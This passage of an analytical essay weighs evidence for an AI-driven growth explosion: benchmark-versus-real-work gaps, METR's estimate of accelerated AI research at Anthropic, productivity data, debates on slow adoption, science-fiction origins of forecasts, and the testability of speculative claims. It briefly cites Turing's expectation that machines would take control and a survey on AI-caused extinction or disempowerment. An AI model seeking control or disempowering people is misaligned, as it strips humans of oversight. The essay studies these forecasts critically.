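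OpenAI's internal data show a similar gap. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of training-run checks but failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. The 46 percent success rate suggests that the agents' time horizon on real work at OpenAI is roughly two to four hours, or a little less, which is about a tenth of the longest horizon on METR's tasks.

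The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is much larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he converted models' scores on Epoch's index into the time horizons they imply on METR's tasks, this time at an 80 percent success rate. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he calculated an implied horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI.

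Part of this gap comes from Naam's conversion. METR's own figure, published almost three months later, was 27 hours for 50 percent success, and the horizon for 80 percent success is always shorter. Some of the tasks OpenAI's staff gave to agents may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. He is still right on his main point, that anyone who reads METR's chart as a forecast of what AI can do in an office will expect too much.

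### Faster research inside AI companies

Models could improve quickly because companies buy more chips, even if AI contributes nothing to the research. To find out how much AI contributes, METR investigated Anthropic, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and interviews with staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

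The estimate surprised people who were far from sceptical. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Outsiders can check little of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The public part of the assessment relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

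METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with a cleaner design. Researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, so the results can't be explained by better researchers choosing the better model. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this was a pilot with a single task, and making a script run faster is the sort of problem AI does best on. The experiment also compared two AI models, so it does not show how fast people would have worked without AI.

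OpenAI is more cautious about the overall pace. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company said it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but OpenAI expected research as a whole to speed up by less than the growth in code and experiments, because of other bottlenecks. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. In November, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), whose title refers to the agents' uneven abilities.

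OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected an earlier timeline, in which AI leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz says METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report. Todd's dates also assume that AI will improve as quickly at tasks requiring judgement as it did at tasks whose results can be checked.

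All this evidence comes from AI research, where AI is particularly well placed to help because a test is usually a computer program and the researchers know the tools better than anyone. Doubling the speed of AI development at one company is a large effect, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument requires a tenfold speed-up across technology as a whole. Outside AI, the evidence is mostly individual successes. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), lists AlphaFold and the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among the signs that AI is speeding up research, but it gives no overall rate.

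### The economy so far

Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) presents a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on data centres between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.63 percent of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, estimated how much this spending had changed the economy by late 2026. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, and he entered this excess into the Federal Reserve's main economic model. Because about three-quarters of it goes on imports, which do not count towards US output, he estimated that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Including the boom in share prices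 raised the estimate to about 0.6 percent.

Furman's 0.3 percent comes from a simulation that covers spending on building data centres but leaves out any effect of the AI inside them on productivity. The figure would be the same even if a company had doubled its output with AI, so sceptics should be careful with it.

The productivity evidence is also weak. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find small effects, based on analysis done mostly in June 2026. They think the recent rise in productivity growth began before generative AI could have caused it. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more negative. In an interview for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") (Feng, 2026), he said that by his calculations total factor productivity was falling in 2026.

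There is no sign yet of an industrial explosion. Furman reports that spending on factory construction, adjusted for costs, fell 22 percent over the past year. The investment boom has been in computers, communications equipment and data centres, while all other private investment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

Furman told Feng that he expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, and rejected the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. His forecast would make a big difference over a lifetime, since output per hour would double in 28 years instead of 47. But a century of progress in a decade would require technology to improve by about 13 percent a year, according to the equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse use.

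Weak productivity figures do not refute MacAskill and Moorhouse, because the explosion they describe begins only once AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires. Tests at Epoch and METR suggest that it cannot do so yet. The 2026 figures are therefore consistent with an explosion in the 2030s and with none. Such figures would count heavily against the explosion only if they persisted for years after AI had matched human researchers.

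### Why adoption might stay slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then at Princeton University, argue that the economic effects of AI would be gradual even if the technology improved very quickly. They separate three stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into applications that work in a particular job. Finally, people and organisations adopt the applications and change how they work to suit them. This last stage, diffusion, can take decades. For example, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rebuilt their factories around them, about forty years after the first power stations.

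Narayanan and Kapoor think safety limits the speed of the later stages wherever mistakes can cause serious harm. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but this has taken more than two decades because it isn't safe to let an unproven car practise on millions of public journeys.

Adoption in such fields is also slow. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit another crime. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. Regulators respond to such failures by demanding more evidence, which slows adoption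 further.

Limits on experiments with people also limit new knowledge. Somebody has to try a drug or economic policy on people to learn whether it works, and societies will not let AI developers run as many of these experiments as they like.

The argument also explains how AI can be popular but have little economic effect. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

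*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group disagrees with them most about self-improvement. It expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, which would produce models so capable that present estimates of what AI cannot do would no longer matter. It also disputes their claim that adoption will be slow, arguing that they looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals never bought good sepsis predictors, but in one study 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospital's approval. A language model also needs little of the integration that older tools required, because a doctor can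 type in a treatment plan and ask what is wrong with it.

AI Futures thinks three adopters of AI matter most: AI companies, governments and the armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know the technology well, so not much stops them from using their newest models to build better ones. In one survey, 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. AI Futures concedes that factories and robots would be slower, but thinks AI advice would help with the engineering and the paperwork.

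Its answer on self-driving cars is that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades of development show how inefficiently today's AI learns from data. Better AI could learn much faster. This is a good reply about learning but less convincing about regulatory approval. A regulator who wants to know how often a new car crashes needs millions of miles of evidence, however quickly the car learned to drive.

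The evidence from 2026 supports each side in a different part of the economy. AI companies behave much as AI Futures expected. According to Udinmwen, some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's estimate for Anthropic is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. In the wider economy, Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Furman told Feng that perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to get large gains from it. Others have become less productive for now because they employ people to experiment with AI, and the experiments have not yet produced gains.

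Neither side has changed its mind much. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed METR's attempt to measure them. The leaders of the AI Futures Project still expect extremely rapid progress fairly soon, according to Naam, who criticises their forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and MacAskill and Moorhouse's both depend on institutions being slow. Narayanan and Kapoor see slow hospitals and regulators as a protection, because AI cannot transform a field until it is allowed in. MacAskill and Moorhouse see the same slowness as the danger. They can both be right if regulators are slow to respond to the organisations that adopt AI quickly. In that case, AI could help a government spy on its opponents long before it made hospitals more productive.

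### Base rates and mechanisms

MacAskill admits that superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, do not share his views. Good forecasters usually begin with a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. The base rate for explosive growth looks very low. American output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for a century and a half, and none of electricity, cars or computers produced a lasting jump to 10 percent.

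MacAskill prefers to ask what would cause an explosion and whether those causes are in place. The strongest point in his favour is that a base rate is only informative if the past cases resemble the present one. Throughout those 150 years, research effort grew by a few percent a year, because researchers had to be born and educated. If AI research effort grows as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the past contains no similar case. The base rate also depends on the period chosen. Growth looks constant over the past 150 years, but over the past 10,000 it has sped up enormously, first with farming and then with industry.

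Superforecasters have a good answer to this, which is that an argument from mechanisms leaves out obstacles nobody has foreseen, while a base rate includes them because past technologies ran into unforeseen obstacles too. MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation shows the danger of relying on mechanisms alone, since its result depends heavily on how well thinking can replace experiments.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely it was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put the probability at 2.3 percent and AI experts at 8.6 percent, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Extrapolating the trends in computing power and algorithms would have produced a better forecast. For economic growth, by contrast, the assumption that the old rate would continue has been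 roughly right every year up to 2026. MacAskill therefore has good grounds for discounting superforecasters' doubts about AI's future capabilities, but much weaker grounds for discounting their doubts about its effect on economic growth.

### Which sceptical claims have lasted

Epoch AI analysed four measures of AI capability and found a clear acceleration that began around the time the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) came out in 2024. The claim that AI progress had hit a wall, which was common late that year, was wrong. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may be smaller on work that is hard to check.

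In 2025, sceptics could also cite METR's randomised trial of that year's coding tools, which found that experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer with AI than without it. The trial was sound, but the tools are out of date. Even the low end of METR's later results at Anthropic suggests that AI now speeds up AI development.

The claim that benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness has held up, though the gap between scores and usefulness is closing. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) recall in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job earlier in 2026, and AI failed every task. By October the best models averaged 65 percent on Epoch's larger set of tasks, and the best score in November was 82 percent. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff rated Anthropic's recent model Opus 5.5 as borderline at designing evaluations, whereas models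 a year earlier had clearly fallen short.

The sceptics' doubts about growth have held up best. No country's productivity figures show anything close to a tenfold acceleration, and nobody has published a measurement of one in any laboratory science. The largest speed-up measured across a whole research programme is METR's estimate of about twofold for Anthropic, and that is for the development of AI itself.

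## The objection that the lists borrow from science fiction

Someone who accepts that a century of progress could fit into a decade may still suspect that novelists and futurists had made several of the ten entries vivid, and that the people who wrote the lists mistook vividness for evidence. Most readers have come across rebellious computers, swarms of tiny machines and galactic empires many times, so a list that includes them can feel plausible before anyone has argued for it.

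Vividness distorts even experts' forecasts. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that relations would be suspended and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events can never be more likely together than one of them is alone. The invasion supplied a story, and many entries on the lists are also stories, in which several things have to happen in turn.

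MacAskill and Moorhouse's criterion for choosing entries does little to keep out ideas from science fiction. In a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they count a development as a grand challenge if decisions about it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 percent of the gap between painless extinction and a perfectly moral, cooperative civilisation. A development that would decide between those two outcomes therefore needs only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening to qualify, and nobody can reliably estimate such small probabilities for machines that don't exist.

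In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill described two ways of finding candidate challenges. One is to model what would follow once AI matched people at crucial tasks. The other is to picture a good future after AGI and ask how humanity could fail to reach it. Anyone using the second method is likely to borrow parts of that picture from earlier depictions of the future.

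### The intelligence explosion

The idea of runaway technological progress is older than the computer. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly spoke of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history.

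Alan Turing and I. J. Good contributed the idea of the thinking machine. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Turing's 1951 remark that such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in 1959 and again in a well-known 1965 paper that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could then design better ones still.

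Good's argument doesn't depend on any novel, but he knew it had also appeared in science fiction. In a passage that flyingpenguin reproduces in *Good 1964*, he found it curious that people so seldom made the point elsewhere, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist who also wrote novels, joined the two traditions. In 1983 he declared a technological Singularity inevitable and thought it unimportant that nobody could yet predict the technical route. In a 1993 paper for NASA, he gave three causes: accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion, and competition, since people would do anything to build superintelligent machines first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil conceded that each technology levels off, but held that successive technologies together produce exponential growth. He extended this pattern back to the Big Bang and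 forward to a Singularity in the mid-2040s.

Kurzweil's best-known opponent, Theodore Modis, thinks such growth always flattens into an S-curve. But Fisher and Severini point out that Modis's S-curve forecasts have failed too. He expected internet use to level off at around 72 percent, but in the United States it is now about 92 percent.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied instead on surveys of experts, from which he concluded that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century. Fisher and Severini suspect that the same ideas influenced the survey results, because many of the experts had probably absorbed them. About 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, and people who find AGI interesting are more likely to answer questions about it.

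This is a good objection to Bostrom's dates. It also applies, less strongly, to a later survey that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite on AI takeover, in which just over half of more than 2,500 AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. But it does not affect their growth calculation, which uses no surveys and does not depend on Kurzweil's history of the universe, so sceptics still have to answer it.

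### Molecular machines

Richard Feynman suggested in a 1959 lecture that people might one day arrange atoms one by one. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), for general readers, and *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book. He proposed factories too small to see, in which mechanical devices would bring reactive molecules together at exactly the right place. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite *Nanosystems* for their definition of atomically precise manufacturing, and describe the technology's goal as a printer for "almost any stable atomic structure".

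Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in 2001 that no such machine could work. He said that to control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to control every atom around it, and that the arms needed to do this would not fit because they are made of atoms too. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom might bond to the arm carrying it and fail to release.

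Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers of this kind. Ribosomes, the parts of cells that make proteins, put molecules in the right place without gripping single atoms. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley accepted the example but said that enzymes and ribosomes need water, and that chemistry of that sort cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would work without water, by mechanical positioning. Smalley said that this left the chemistry unexplained.

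Smalley and Drexler did not settle the matter, because Smalley had refuted a design that Drexler disowned, and Drexler could not point to a working example of the one he defended. The physicist Richard Jones, who argued for a nanotechnology closer to biology, reviews what happened next in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines. He sees "close to zero progress" towards Drexler's version since 2005, whereas the biological approach helped to produce a covid vaccine.

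Some of Drexler's supporters blame the lack of results on the American scientific establishment, which shut him out. Jones agrees that it treated him unfairly, and calls him "interestingly wrong", but doubts that the exclusion explains the lack of results. He thinks Europe or East Asia would have built such machines if a billion dollars a year for a decade could have produced them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also appeal to biology, and their argument has the same difficulty as Drexler's. Cells prove that molecular machines can build proteins and copy themselves, but not that any machine could print almost any stable structure. The entry is stronger where it stays close to cells. One of its examples is mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, against which natural immune systems would have little defence. Biologists warned of these in 2024 on the basis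 of their own research, which did not depend on Drexler's factories.

### Probes that copy themselves

Von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself from a stored description, several years before biologists discovered the structure of DNA. By 1980 engineers and astronomers were applying the idea to spacecraft. A probe would travel to another star system, build copies of itself from local materials and send them on, so one launch could eventually spread probes across the whole galaxy. The physicist Frank Tipler argued from this that intelligent aliens don't exist, since their probes would already be here.

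Novelists were writing about self-copying machines in space during the same decades, and it is hard to say who borrowed from whom. Jones traces the wider dream of settling space back through the physicist Gerard O'Neill to Russian visionaries such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. Drexler began his career working on O'Neill's plans for space colonies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add their own calculations, partly following a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. They estimate that two grams of storage as compact as DNA could hold the brain maps of a million people and the genomes of 10,000 species. An acorn weighs about a gram and contains the machinery to grow an oak, so they see no obvious reason why the seed of a civilisation should weigh much more than ten grams. These estimates cover what physics permits but leave out the hard part, which is building a machine of any size that can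 arrive somewhere with no industry and create an industry there.

MacAskill and Moorhouse openly disagree with the suggestion in popular stories that war between stars favours the attacker. They think it favours the defender, because of the distances and because a cloud of dust could destroy anything approaching near the speed of light. They say they know of no standard discussion of the question. Yet if defence is easier, whoever reaches a star system first may keep it indefinitely, which is their main reason for wanting international agreement beforehand.

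### What the critics argue

Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) is the fullest attack on this tradition. Becker has a doctorate in cosmology and, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025), believed as a child that the future lay in space. He now describes an "ideology of technological salvation" whose followers, in Jones's summary, assume that every human problem is technological, that solving it will make someone very rich, and that technology will let people escape their limits, including death. Becker thinks fear of death explains much of the ideology's appeal.

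Becker also makes direct arguments. The Space Review quotes his remark in *More Everything Forever* that "Mars would make Antarctica look like Tahiti". The strength of that argument depends on conditions on Mars, regardless of what novelists have written about the place. By contrast, the claim about fear of death might explain why billionaires find a forecast attractive, but it cannot show that the forecast is wrong. It also fits some entries on the lists badly, such as the question of who pays when an AI agent causes harm, which is unrelated to escaping death.

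*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024) argues that much of the drive to build AGI has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, that the old prejudices survive among those building it, and that talk of safety helps them avoid accountability. The acronym in the title stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The criticism applies directly to MacAskill, who helped to found effective altruism and is a prominent longtermist.

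In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questions whether the label is informative. The argument from ancestry is weak in any case. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who founded much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, but that is no reason to distrust correlation coefficients. Gebru and Torres are more persuasive about the people who write the lists than about the forecasts in them. If those people come from a small group with similar backgrounds and reading, they will probably overlook some of the same things.

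In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (May 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi complain that "speculative non-fiction" about AGI misleads clever people. They say novelists are usually more careful about complexity and seldom claim to be prophets. Farrell and Shalizi find the predicted futures "not nearly weird enough", because real technologies collide with real institutions in ways that no single vision captures.

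Farrell and Shalizi prefer to compare AI with markets and bureaucracies, which also reduce a complicated world to simpler summaries, such as prices and census categories, so that large numbers of people can act together. A language model is a summary of a huge body of text. Its developers train it to do well on average, so they accept worse results in rare situations in exchange for better results in common ones. An office that relied on such a model would therefore tend to make its worst decisions about unusual people, perhaps without any warning that it was doing so. None of MacAskill and Moorhouse's ten headings covers this problem, although it does not require superintelligence and may already be happening.

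The essay's history is less reliable. Farrell and Shalizi say that debates about AI grow out of the science fiction of the 1990s, but Turing and Good had made the central argument decades earlier. They also present comparison with the Industrial Revolution as an alternative to thinking about a Singularity, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse use that comparison to support their list.

### What an idea's origin can prove

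H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, though he got details wrong, such as having the bombs go on exploding for weeks. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year, and later assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Anybody who had dismissed the danger because it came from a novel would have been wrong.

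People remember that fiction anticipated the atomic bomb and forget its failed predictions, so one success doesn't make it a good source of forecasts. Novelists choose ideas that make good stories, so they favour enemies with intentions and sudden turning points over subjects like procurement rules. An idea's familiarity from fiction therefore shouldn't count as evidence for or against it, and its supporters need evidence from elsewhere. A practical test is whether someone who had never encountered the fiction would arrive at the same entry from present evidence.

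Someone with no interest in science fiction could have arrived at some of the items on the lists from evidence alone. By late 2026, METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed was enough to suggest AI that speeds up AI research. Knowledge of past coups and present drones is enough to suggest that a ruler might replace disloyal soldiers with obedient machines. The general-purpose molecular printer is harder to reach this way, because the evidence from cells falls well short of supporting one. Physics gives some support to self-copying probes, but someone starting from today's spacecraft would probably think of satellites and mining rights long before other galaxies.

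Comparing lists by people who have read different things is a rough test of this objection. The agenda by Brynjolfsson and his fellow economists overlaps with MacAskill and Moorhouse's list on concentrated power, income, information and safety, but not on space or the moral status of AI. The comparison is imperfect because the economists were looking for economic questions, but it suggests that the overlapping entries depend less on what one group has read.

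Insect-sized drones sound like the most fictional weapon on the list, but they hold up fairly well against the objection. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 1996 report on tiny robots in warfare from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and a 2025 paper on a flying robot the size of an insect. But people remember the image of a single aircraft hangar holding a drone for everyone on Earth. In the footnote behind that image, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a drone measuring 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres a volume of 16 cubic centimetres, when it should be 32. With the correct figure, their ten billion drones need 320,000 cubic metres, and their example hangar holds about 260,000. This mistake hardly matters to the argument, since a second hangar would hold the rest. The bigger problem is that the image makes the weapon seem close without showing that anyone could manufacture ten billion drones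 or guide them to their targets.

The test is limited because fiction has helped to create some of the present evidence. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a favourable review of Becker's book, reports that people who expected the Singularity founded OpenAI and persuaded rich backers to pay for it. Farrell allows that the first breakthroughs might never have happened without such visions, which he agrees are "not inherently stupid". This complicates the critics' case, because the history they cite shows that fiction can influence what gets built. If some of the richest people alive grew up wanting to settle space, governments have more reason to decide who may claim an asteroid. Money and enthusiasm can make a project happen sooner, but only if it is technically possible.

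### Acceleration and influence

MacAskill and Moorhouse anticipated this complaint, writing that an intelligence explosion "turns far-future or sci-fi sounding issues into matters of near-term concern". If a century of progress takes ten years, people alive today will have to deal with developments that would otherwise have arrived in 2100.

This is correct, but it assumes the growth calculation, so it cannot persuade anyone who doubts that calculation. It also applies only to technologies that ordinary progress would have delivered within about a century. If Drexler's factories would have taken three hundred years, a century of progress in a decade would not produce them, and if Smalley was right that they are impossible, no amount of progress would.

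MacAskill's other reply comes from experience. He told 80,000 Hours that he attended the seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and found them frustrating because they seemed "pie-in-the-sky" and unlikely to have much effect. He now says he was wrong, because the book became enormously influential, and he hopes early work on other challenges could have a similar influence.

That is a reasonable answer to whether such research can change anything, but it doesn't show that the research is accurate. Renaissance alchemists, as Farrell recalls, won the support of Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II but never made gold. Farrell also treats the influence of these ideas as part of the problem. He says prominent people in the Biden administration expected something like Vinge's Singularity soon, and that this was the main reason they restricted China's access to advanced chips. If the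 expectation was mistaken, its influence made things worse.

MacAskill gives better evidence in the same interview. Since 2017 he has compared people who reason from mechanisms with people who expect old patterns to continue, and he thinks the first group did better on the spread of covid, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. He wishes he had kept score more formally. In all these cases the successful forecasters were extending trends in things that people already measured, such as infections or computing power. Forecasts of AI research effort also extend measured trends, but nobody has a comparable trend for molecular factories or self-copying probes.

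## The objection that the claims cannot be tested

Anyone can check next year whether computing power has kept growing, but it is much harder to say what they could observe by then that would count against claims about self-copying probes. Critics who say the claims behind the lists cannot be tested may mean any of three things, and a good reply to one can leave the others unanswered.

Some critics mean that no observation could refute the claim. Few entries have that problem, although "unknown unknowns" comes close, since ten years without a surprise would not show that none was coming. Forecasts with distant dates have a milder form of the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century. Suppose someone gives it a 60 percent chance, spread evenly over the years from 2026 to 2100. Ten years without an explosion should lower that figure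 only to about 57 percent. If the same person had put half of the 60 percent before 2036, the same ten years should lower it to about 43 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that an explosion may well begin by 2035, which gives an early date but no probability.

Other critics object that the test would come too late. For example, we could conclusively confirm that a ruler with obedient machines can stay in power for good only if one did so. Still others object that even when a claim has a date and a clear outcome, nobody may have a sound reason to put its probability at 50 percent rather than 1 percent.

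### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

Nordmann (2007) made a similar objection in *If and Then*, arguing that in debates about nanotechnology "an imagined future overwhelms the present". Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, was writing about ethicists who debated what the technology might do to people, such as making them immortal or letting machines read their thoughts. He noticed that their sentences often began with an "if" about a technology that might be possible and ended with a "then" about what had to be done now. By the end of the sentence, the writer had stopped treating the technology as uncertain.

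Two of Nordmann's examples could have come from MacAskill and Moorhouse's list. One is that if molecular manufacturing becomes possible within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for global abundance. The other is that if machines act more and more independently, we need to change the criminal law to hold them responsible. His most extreme example is about ageing. It is reasonable to say that if doctors could ever stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann warns against shortening this to the claim that, however unlikely the research is to succeed, anyone who doubts it today is an accomplice to murder.

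Nordmann also describes how writers make a remote "if" look close, for example by extending a past trend. According to the draft minutes of a workshop on links between brains and computers, patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 bits a minute a few years later. At a similar rate of progress, they might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nobody at the workshop had to defend the assumption that progress would continue at that rate. The projection proved too optimistic but not absurd. In 2023 a Stanford team reported an implant that let a woman who could no longer speak clearly produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

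Another way to shield a claim from testing is to reverse the burden of proof. Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that Bostrom had gone from "nobody can be sure this is impossible" to "we should take this seriously", and that the same reasoning would justify preparing for almost anything. The example weakened Nordmann's objection, since by 2026 human-level AI before 2050 was no longer a fanciful idea. But he was right about the logic, because the good reasons to take AI seriously came from what AI systems could do.

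Nordmann's model is the response to global warming. People first asked whether the warming trend was real and would continue, and then what could slow it, rather than starting with the ethics of life in a flooded world. He also asks writers to separate what the laws of nature allow from what engineers can build, a distinction that matters a great deal for Drexler's factories.

He also argues that people have a limited amount of ethical concern and should not waste it on incredible futures. He adds that questions about radically improved human beings make no sense, because nobody can judge from outside what would count as a better kind of human. This last argument has little bearing on most of the lists, which concern weapons, law and political power.

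Nordmann does not want ethicists to ignore the future. He is happy for philosophers to use wild scenarios as thought experiments, provided they do not believe them. He also suggests treating a projection as reasonable if researchers are already being funded to work towards it. AI that automates AI research passes this test easily, since OpenAI openly aims to build an automated AI researcher, but probes to other galaxies fail it.

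### Roache's defence of speculation

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. King, Whitaker and Jones summarise her argument in *Speculative Ethics* before criticising it. She argued that some speculative possibilities would do great harm or great good, and that people ought to work out which to avoid and which to pursue. This requires ethical judgement, so they ought to think about speculative possibilities. If ethicists waited for each technology to arrive, scientists would have no guidance while choosing what to develop. Roache concluded that how speculative a question is matters less than how much of value depends on it.

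King and colleagues accept that some unlikely possibilities deserve attention, but say that her argument does not show which ones. There are infinitely many, so nobody can examine them all.

One analogy is a child lost in a cave. Most people would send a rescue team even if it would probably fail, so a small chance of success can justify a large effort. King and colleagues change the story so that several children are lost in different caves and there are too few rescuers. The teams should then go first to the caves where they are most likely to succeed. This is a good answer, but it assumes that the stakes are the same in every cave. If one cave held a hundred children, a team might reasonably go there despite worse odds. MacAskill and Moorhouse think about their challenges in roughly this way.

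The other example is antibiotics. Roache pointed out that bacteria resistant to every antibiotic were not yet a problem, but that people were clearly right to prepare for them. King and colleagues reply that resistance was already killing people. Patients infected with resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* were significantly more likely to die than similar patients with non-resistant strains, even when one drug still worked against the resistant ones. Doctors looking for alternatives were therefore working on a present harm as well as a future one. This suggests a useful way to rank speculative problems: by whether they extend something people can already measure.

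King and colleagues accept speculation as legitimate but want people to weigh it against present and imminent problems by the size and likelihood of the harm. Roache also accepts that some possibilities are too unlikely to be worth the time, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* likewise defends speculation, arguing that it can raise questions and bring out values that people would otherwise miss. Armin Grunwald accepts speculation too, but says that its users must first be clear about what they know, and that the result is exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics.

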